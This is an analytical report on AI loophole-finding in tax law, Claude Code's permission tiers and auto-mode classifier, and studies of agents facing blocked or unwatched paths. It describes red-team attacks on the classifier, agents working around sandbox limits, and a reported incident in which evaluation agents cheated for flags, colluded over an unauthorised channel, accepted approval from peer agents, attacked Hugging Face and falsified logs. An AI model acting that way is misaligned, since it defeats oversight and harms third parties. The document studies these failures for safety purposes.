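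Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but on average its plans matched 61% of the real amendments. In the drug-patent rules, the first loopholes it found matched a 2003 reform and then a 2013 Supreme Court decision. Later ones matched limits that Congress has considered but not passed.

The training contributed less to this result than the paper claims. Sampling many plans from the same model without training matched 54%. The model may also have read about some of the loopholes, since the researchers chose publicly documented ones. They partly addressed this by testing the model on rules for invented worlds, where it found 52% of the planted loopholes with training and 61% with plain sampling. Memory therefore can't explain all of the model's success, but the training did not help in those worlds.

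The matching was also generous at times. For airline tickets, the researchers credited one paragraph of money-saving travel advice with anticipating nine of ten amendments. Human reviewers checked 100 plan-amendment pairs, half of which the automated judge had called matches, and agreed with the judge on 93. So most of the matches are probably sound, but a plan can name a loophole in passing without working out how to use it, which is much harder.

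### Disregarding a transaction that only saves tax

American courts can use the economic substance doctrine to address gaps in the tax code that no drafter foresaw. It lets them disregard a transaction that follows the code's wording but has no meaningful purpose apart from saving tax. *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez) traces the doctrine to *Gregory v. Helvering*. Congress wrote the doctrine into the code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction counts only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, in both cases apart from federal income tax.

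Suppose a company passes an asset around a circle of its own subsidiaries. It ends up with the same cash and property as before, but the wording of the tax code appears to give it a $10 million loss, which would save it $2.1 million at the 21% corporate tax rate. A court can ignore the loss because nothing changed except the tax bill. That reason would not apply if the company had sold a failing business to a stranger at a $10 million loss.

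The company would then owe the $2.1 million and a penalty of 20% of that sum, or 40% if it had not disclosed the transaction on its return. Good faith is no defence. Even so, the gamble can pay. Let r be the penalty rate and p the chance that the IRS notices the transaction and wins. Ignoring interest and fees,

expected gain = tax saved × (1 − p − r × p)

The gain is positive whenever p is below 1 ÷ (1 + r), which is 71% for the 40% penalty. A strategy that would certainly lose in court is therefore worth trying if the IRS has less than a 71% chance of noticing it, so o1-preview's strategy could do harm even if a judge would probably reject it. A duty to report such transactions helps by making them easier to notice.

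A drawback of the economic substance doctrine is that taxpayers can't always tell when it applies. In November 2025 the US Tax Court held in *Patel v. Commissioner* that a court must decide whether the doctrine is relevant to a transaction before applying it, according to National Law Review's *Tax Court Confirms Codified Economic Substance Doctrine Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination* (2025). Two federal district courts had found no such separate requirement.

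In April 2026, a federal appeals court ruled two to one against the telecommunications group Liberty Global, which had claimed a $2.4 billion deduction by using a gap between the dates on which two parts of a 2017 tax law took effect. Proskauer's *In Liberty Global the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* (2026) explains that the majority held the economic substance doctrine relevant at least when a taxpayer tries to "mechanically utilize" the code for a benefit Congress did not intend. The court judged the plan as a whole, even though some of its steps may have been ordinary business transactions. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court* (2026) criticizes the decision for offering no meaningful guidance and says it is in tension with the Tax Court's.

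Congress's intent is often unclear too. In the earlier case *Summa Holdings*, another appeals court let business owners combine two tax breaks created more than 20 years apart, noting that Congress had explicitly enacted both. A careful taxpayer could read that case and *Liberty Global* and still not know how a court would treat a new combination. The National Law Review article suggests that even people using long-respected plans consider disclosing them as a precaution. This uncertainty discourages people from exploiting gaps, but it also burdens people who are not trying to exploit them.

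### How far the findings carry beyond tax

AI search should help most where the rules are public, many of them interact, and a program can calculate the result. The chip thresholds are easy to calculate, but the 2022 rule was so short that Nvidia hardly needed AI to see that it could get under the threshold by cutting the interconnect speed, and the $10,000 cash threshold is even simpler.

Bank capital rules before 2007 were much more like tax law. Banks combined capital rules, accounting rules and their own contractual definitions of default, and could calculate exactly how much money they saved. A capable model given all those texts might have found the conduit structure, or warned the regulators about it.

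Search is less useful when the outcome depends on facts or official judgement. A model could write 50 descriptions of a hiring tool, but it couldn't calculate which ones an authority would accept under the AI Act's test of intended purpose. When BIS decides chip licences case by case, much of the basis for its decisions isn't in any text a model could search.

Liu and colleagues' results give this argument only mixed support. Their model matched 80% of the amendments to international tax rules, 90% for bankruptcy and 40% for insider trading. In longer runs it matched 80% for US government purchasing but only 30% for the salary cap in professional basketball, even though the cap is highly numerical. These figures are noisy, since the insider-trading result ranged from 30% to 60% depending on the training settings. More importantly, the simulator scored every plan, which gave each set of rules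 a calculable outcome, so the experiment can't show how much harder the search becomes when outcomes can't be calculated.

The LessWrong post *Can we rely on law* applies these results to AI regulation and export controls, and says recent research suggests that frontier models are "exceptionally good at finding legal loopholes". Liu and colleagues, whose study the post relies on, tested no closed frontier models. It is only a guess that those models are better at finding loopholes than Qwen3-30B, though they may well be.

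### Closing gaps before anyone uses them

The security researcher Bruce Schneier thinks AI will change the speed, scale and scope of the search for loopholes. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier (2021) compares tax loopholes to software bugs and points out that governments fix laws far more slowly than companies fix software. In *New Book*, a post about his later book, he adds that existing remedies reflect the pace at which humans find loopholes and would not withstand an AI that found dozens or hundreds in financial regulations.

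*Shelter Check* proposes that the authorities search for gaps first. Congressional staff would check a draft bill against existing law, judges' clerks a draft opinion, and the IRS a draft regulation. If the software found a gap, the drafters could change the wording before anyone relied on it. Software companies already do something similar. Microsoft began using a program called a model checker to catch faulty device drivers before they shipped, as Shapiro (2026) recounts in *Posting Through the Singularity*.

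Drafters have a large advantage here. Suppose there are 100,000 legal texts and each strategy combines two of them. Checking one new text takes 100,000 comparisons, while checking all the existing texts against each other takes

100,000 × 99,999 ÷ 2 = 4,999,950,000

If a strategy needs three texts, the numbers rise to about 5 billion and 167 trillion. In both cases the drafter's search is tens of thousands of times smaller.

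People looking for gaps in laws already in force probably have the advantage. Blair-Stanek and colleagues expected tax advisers to afford the computing more easily than the IRS or academics. Advisers can also afford expert review. At o1-preview's success rate, an adviser would have to review about three strategies to find one that works. If each review took nine hours at $1,000 an hour, the reviews would cost about $30,000, very little compared with a large company's tax bill. The adviser's client keeps the saving, but an official who finds the same gap may have to persuade Congress to close it.

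Closing gaps seems to make the remaining ones less valuable. When Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds on five sets of rules, the model kept finding loopholes, including 65 for airline tickets. But in most cases its highest score came early, and in four of the five sets none of its plans passed in the last round. The researchers stress that the search never settled, which is true, but a regulator would welcome the fall in profits. However, a legislature can't amend a law 100 times in quick succession, and dozens of new prohibitions would probably block some ordinary business.

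*Shelter Check* also proposed making taxpayers report any strategy that they or their advisers found with AI, unless the tool was publicly available. That exception made sense in 2022, when the worry was secret software at large accounting firms. But the apparently new strategy came from a publicly available model, so the proposed rule would not have covered it. A reporting rule based on what a transaction does would be harder to avoid than one based on how someone thought of it.

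The IRS uses AI to help choose returns for audit and find fraud, according to GAO's *Inside the IRS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Searching returns can reveal a scheme only after people have used it, and works best when many people use the same one. If AI lets each adviser produce a different strategy for each client, the IRS will have fewer repeated patterns to find and more reason to search the law itself for gaps.

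## Permission tiers in an AI coding agent: Claude Code

Claude Code is an AI agent for programmers, made by the AI company Anthropic. It reads and edits the files in a software project and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Some shell commands are harmless, such as running a test, but others could wipe a company's database, so Claude Code sorts its actions into tiers and holds some of them for the user to review. Each review takes the user time, and the user can change which actions need one.

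### Manual approval

By default, Claude Code originally asked the user before every file edit and every shell command, except read-only commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes this as safe but says it kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

When Claude Code asks for permission to run a shell command, the user can usually answer "Yes, and don't ask again" instead of just yes or no. According to Anthropic's documentation, this saves a rule that lets similar commands through in every later session on the same project. Users can also write their own rules. Allow rules let an action through, ask rules force a prompt, and deny rules block the action. If several rules match, deny rules take precedence over ask rules, and ask rules take precedence over allow rules.

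A single answer to a prompt can therefore move a whole family of commands into the lowest tier indefinitely. Users who want almost no prompts can turn on a bypass mode, which Anthropic recommends only on isolated machines where the agent can't do much damage.

### Auto mode

In March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers.

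| Tier | Actions | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything the user's own narrow rules allow | None |
| 2 | Creating and editing files inside the project | None beforehand, but the user can inspect the changes later |
| 3 | Everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | A classifier allows or blocks the action |

Edits inside the project receive light oversight because programmers normally use version control, software that records each change and can reverse it.

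The classifier is a second AI model. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If that stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it before deciding. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

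A user's allow rule compares the wording of a command with a pattern, whereas the classifier is instructed to assess what the action would do and whether the user authorised it. For example, uploading code to a team's private store may be routine, but uploading it to a public site would be a leak. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, but a request that names that action does.

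When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any standing rule broad enough to let almost every command skip the classifier. Narrow rules stay in force. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of broad rules will never be complete, and warns in its configuration guide that even a narrow rule can let through a destructive variant of a command that the rule's author didn't foresee. Users can instead send nearly all shell commands to the classifier, but then they have to wait for a decision on each one.

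Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August. According to Anthropic's documentation, by November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, except in organisations that use a special configuration for health data.

### Rules that block an action outright

The classifier applies its own rules in a fixed order. Hard denials come first, and they apply even if the user asked for the action. The built-in hard denial covers sending private data such as code or passwords to outsiders. Soft denials come next and cover destructive actions such as mass deletion. A listed exception can override a soft denial, and so can a request that specifically describes the action.

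The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally to do something that a hard denial forbids. That extra step makes it harder to approve a leak by reflex, but it doesn't stop a determined user.

Claude Code checks the deny rules in its settings before the classifier runs, and they apply even in bypass mode. A company can put these rules in settings that its developers can't override. Soft denials are less reliable for this, because a developer can override the company's rule by adding a personal exception. Deny rules match only the usual wording of a command, so Anthropic recommends also limiting what the agent can reach on the computer.

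The hard denials also last only as long as the people in charge of the settings keep them. For example, a user who replaces the built-in list without keeping its contents loses the rule against leaking data.

Anthropic can also tighten the boundary through software updates. In March the classifier had just over 20 default rules for blocking actions, and by November Anthropic listed more than 40 kinds of blocked action.

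### Why the old default failed

Users approved 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's figure in March was 93%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading the prompts. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, so they were willing to reject some things.

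The contrast with plans is suggestive, but sending a plan back for changes is a normal part of planning, and a plan is also easier to understand than a prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in coding tools show a raw command on a single line, which gives the reviewer very little information. A short command that runs a script, for instance, doesn't show what the script does. Users may have approved such prompts because they were tired of them, or because they couldn't tell what they were approving.

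Both problems appear in research from outside Anthropic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some cases involved both. The reports can't show how often agents cause damage, because they cover only cases where something went wrong.

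*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Teaching people about the risks may therefore do little to improve their reviewing, but the difference could also arise because heavy users hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, so their figures may not hold for developers in general.

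People who work on these systems call the problem approval fatigue, meaning that reviewers pay less attention as the requests pile up.

### How users widened the lowest tier

Many users also stopped the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing permission for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had given blanket permission to programs that can run any script, which Anthropic considers essentially the same.

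It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with standing permissions. If they are shares of all active users, nearly half of users had in effect switched off review of shell commands; otherwise, about a quarter had. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in bypass mode.

People widened the low tier, usually for convenience, and nothing in these figures suggests that the agent was trying to avoid review. An agent working under such a rule may take a lightly monitored path on every task without trying to avoid oversight, because its user has removed the monitoring from the ordinary path.

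Banks and chipmakers moved their activity below a boundary that someone else had set, whereas in Claude Code the reviewer moved the boundary itself. The reviewer had a good reason to do this, because every prompt immediately takes up their time, while the harm it might prevent is rare and may fall on an employer or a customer.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work well when a task is drifting off course, but it is much less useful against a command that permanently deletes something in under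 a second.

### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare people with the classifier directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

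According to Anthropic's totals, the testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Adding the testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89% to just under 90%.

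The testers also got worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't be the main reason the overall rate was low, because five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. They may have already been in the habit of clicking "yes", or they may not have cared much about a test environment that held nothing of theirs. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been clicking fastest from the start.

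A programmer working on a real product has more to lose than the testers had, so 13.6% is probably too low an estimate for careful professional use. But more motivated testers would still have had to do several times better to reach 89%.

The study has two other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents run for longer. The results also cover only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% can't be judged without a false alarm rate.

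### Real sessions and staged attacks

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live customer database. Among flagged sessions that used manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

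These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. If people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, the same percentages would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then look slightly worse. Anthropic has not published the numbers needed to rule this out.

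Users also chose their own mode, and may choose manual approval for the riskiest work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories from Anthropic, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode to check each action by hand when working on live systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review works as well as auto mode.

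For a harder test, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo shared the attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The improved classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, so the improvement wasn't just memorisation. The 7% includes attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the miss rate on new attacks alone may be somewhat higher.

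Anthropic warns against applying the 7% to normal use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points. The figure may be too pessimistic for everyday mistakes, which aren't designed to escape notice. It is even weaker evidence of how often an agent would attempt something harmful.

Another test used hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with the permission checks switched off, so most of the protection came from the models rather than the tiers.

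### False alarms and misses in March

The figures Anthropic published in March show the classifier's trade-offs more clearly. Its engineers measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
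| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from 85 to 4 per 1,000 harmless actions, but it also makes the classifier miss more than twice as many dangerous actions. Anthropic chose to accept those misses because an agent that stops 85 times in 1,000 actions would annoy people much as the old prompts did.

The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

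In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. The user might have approved something similar earlier, for example, or made a vague request that seemed to cover the action. The engineers tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

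The miss rates of 17% in March, 11% in the tester study and 7% in Apollo's test don't establish steady progress, because the test material changed along with the classifier. The testers' commands were clearly dangerous, while many of the 52 real cases depended on what the user had meant. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent evaluation on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found more misses, partly because one tier is exempt from review by design.

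In March Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action. In August it concluded that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. These statements are compatible because few users check every action carefully. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### The cost of asking more often

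Moving an action into a higher tier does not always make an agent safer, because when the reviewer is a person, each extra prompt uses up some of the attention available for the others. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary guards for the same agent. One prompts the reviewer five times and gets five careful answers, while the other sends hundreds of prompts, so the reviewer may stop reading them and approve the one malicious request.

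The trade-off can be written as

share of dangerous actions caught = share that reaches the reviewer × share the reviewer then rejects

Suppose only the riskiest commands need approval, and this narrow tier includes 60% of the dangerous ones. A reviewer who rejects 17% of the dangerous commands they see, as the testers did early in a session, catches about 10% of all dangerous commands. If every command needs approval, the reviewer sees all the dangerous ones, but a reviewer who is past the 50th prompt and rejects only 5% of them catches about half as many. At these rates, the narrow tier catches more as long as it includes over about 29% of the dangerous commands (5 ÷ 17). The calculation assumes that the prompts themselves caused the decline in rejections, which the tester study suggests but doesn't prove.

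But asking for approval less often isn't enough to restore attention. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

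The people with standing rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% in the group that had to review every action and 54% when the model did the reviewing. Most had set their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved the action when prompted. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under standing rules.

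Yan's results also show that people can review well under some conditions. Participants who had to review every action did at least as well as the model, and far better than Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which should have been refused, and they had just practised on examples. A programmer who sees hundreds of routine commands for each dangerous one is not reminded in this way of what the prompts are for.

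Some companies now use the classifier for routine work and keep human approval for a few kinds of action. In Vorwerck's account, a platform engineering manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails and other messages to people. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but reads each review of a colleague's code before Claude sends it. Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that it is safe. But they see few approval prompts, and each one shows a message they can read and understand.

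## What agents did when a path was blocked or unwatched

In Claude Code, users removed much of the review themselves. An experiment published in August 2026 and an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provide evidence about what agents do when a control stops them or when they find an unmonitored channel.

### Blocked paths in Boundary-Bench

Companies usually restrict what software can do on their computers, but researchers mostly test coding agents without those limits. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference such restrictions make, using a test called Boundary-Bench. The study gave 89 tasks to each of 12 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Each combination tried every task three times at each of three levels of access, for a total of 9,612 trials.

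At the open level, the agent had full control of its machine. At the middle level, it had no administrator rights. The strictest level also limited it to a fixed list of websites and let it change files in only a few folders. Nobody told the agents about these limits, so an agent discovered one only when an action failed.

All 12 combinations solved fewer tasks and cost more to run at the strictest level than at the open one, but the proportions varied widely among them.

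| Model | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (largest loss of success) | −18.3 points | +21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest rise in cost) | −18.0 points | +16.0% |
| Grok 4.5 (smallest loss, largest rise in cost) | −7.1 points | +167.3% |

Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest limits, which explains part of each model's lost points. On the other 82, Claude Sonnet 5 lost 13.5 points and Grok 4.5 lost only 2.4.

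Davidovich and colleagues write that some agents retried a blocked action, some found another route and some gave up. Their figures give little support to the claim that agents gave up. On the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs that failed unusually early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. Most of the agents that failed because of the limits kept working until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution.

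The counts of blocked actions also suggest that agents persisted. At the strictest level, 675 of the 2,051 trials with complete records included at least one blocked action, and in some trials agents hit more than one kind of limit.

| Limit | Trials that hit it |
|---|---|
| Websites outside the list | 500 |
| Administrator rights | 283 |
| Protected folders | 158 |

Trials that hit the website limit hit it 10.5 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for administrator rights. Some of the repeated hits may be agents trying again, and some may be ordinary software automatically retrying a failed connection.

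The researchers read 200 restricted runs by GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks to see how the agent got around the restrictions. The typical cost of a run roughly tripled, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as building a tool from source code when it couldn't download a finished copy.

Most of this is legitimate problem-solving. The limits applied to every program an agent started, and the researchers checked before each run that the limits worked, so any workaround had to stay within them. An agent that can't reach the usual site for a package and gets it from an allowed one is doing what a sensible employee would do. The experiment varied what agents could reach, not how closely they were watched, so it can't show whether agents prefer unwatched routes. It does show that many agents will put a lot of extra effort into getting past an obstacle, which is dangerous if the controls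 have left a harmful path open.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In early July 2026, OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access.

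The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised. Between 8 and 13 July these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The attackers got into parts of the company's live systems and obtained some private data. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

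Most of the trouble started with tasks that the agents couldn't solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel. Task for task, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the others:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

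Many agents had already obtained their flags by cheating. But they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for information about the scorer. METR had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
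| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |

A quarter of the agents were also labeled as having an assignment from another agent, and about a fifth as trying to help the others. METR did not have time to check these labels closely, but overall they match OpenAI's account.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed days earlier with the flags they already had.

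### What the agents knew

The agents often recognised that they were outside the scope of their task. METR found no agent that believed attacking Hugging Face was part of the test, although it checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents refused to take part. Others objected to particular tactics, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulative toward a real person. But among agents that had been on the channel for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a human. It found at most six, and none of them sent an alert.

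Some agents asked each other for approval instead. OpenAI describes one that hesitated because the user had not authorised it to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Requiring an agent to wait for approval does little good if it will accept approval from another agent.

Training probably contributed to this behaviour. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to settings without one. The company also found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the test environment became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. These attempts sometimes earned a higher score, so training reinforced them.

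### The monitoring that was not running

OpenAI uses chain-of-thought monitors, AI systems that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of cheating or other misconduct. Before the incident, these monitors covered many of OpenAI's main training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents. They did not run on these evaluations.

OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which means by about 10 July. The alert that actually led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident. METR did not investigate how well the safeguards worked, so the estimate also has no outside check.

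An earlier alarm would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI's technical report says that in late May an internal team noticed agents using an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed the tests three days later. The leaders of the response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages.

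The evaluations also lacked protections that OpenAI gives its customers. One is a second model that reviews risky actions, much like the classifier in Claude Code. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on records of the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. In a separate test, the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's products made its models less likely to break into infrastructure, in the best case by a factor of 100 or more.

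### Had test environments become a lightly monitored tier?

An unreleased model that was practising break-ins received less monitoring than an employee's everyday coding agent. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that it had concentrated monitoring on internal coding rather than research.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some of the safeguards, because a filter that blocks hacking would have prevented it from finding out how well the model could hack. That doesn't explain why there was no monitor that only read the agent's reasoning and alerted staff, since such a monitor would not have changed the score. The computing required may be part of the explanation, since OpenAI says it now uses significantly more computing for monitoring.

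OpenAI seems to have treated isolation as a proxy for safety. What an agent tries to do matters less if it can't reach the internet or other agents. Isolation became a weaker proxy as models got better at breaking out, which is a case of drift. OpenAI, not the agents, chose this tier, and the agents then found an unwatched channel inside it.

The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

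Capability is a better basis for this boundary than isolation because it is closer to the source of the danger. But the new rule applies to models individually, and METR found that the agents together achieved things that probably none of them could have done alone. The rule would not cover a large group of slightly weaker agents, which could also be dangerous.

European reporting rules may have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that they may not apply to the research model that did most of the work, because OpenAI used it only internally.

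### How far to trust the investigation

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the period the investigation would cover, from 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded the first warning signs in May and most of the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits considering whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but stands by its conclusions.

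A bigger problem is that the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, because many were millions of tokens long. METR noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and can't rule out that it lied. This makes the findings about motives and concealment less certain than the basic facts of the intrusion, which OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated separately.

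The agents had also interfered with some of the evidence. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them apparently small tests, whereas OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records or kinds of interference. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which predates the attack, contains no case of an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing evidence. METR concluded from this that routine monitoring could have caught every incident in the collection, but that conclusion depends on records that agents can't falsify.

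*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic and that its report includes almost none of the reasoning of its models or employees. The complaint about the models is fair for the technical report but less so for the accompanying blog post, which quotes them at some length. The omission of the employees' reasoning is more serious, because without it outsiders can't tell why the people on call let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June.

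### How often different models cheat

The incident involved two models from one company, and other models may behave quite differently. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. The figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash below comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

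| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

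The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so agents can be made capable without cheating often. The rates don't predict how often agents cheat in everyday use, because Gray Swan keeps its test items private and outsiders can't judge how strongly the items encourage cheating. A low rate on ordinary tasks also doesn't show how a model would behave after days of work on an impossible one.

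How inclined agents are to cheat also depends on their instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure.

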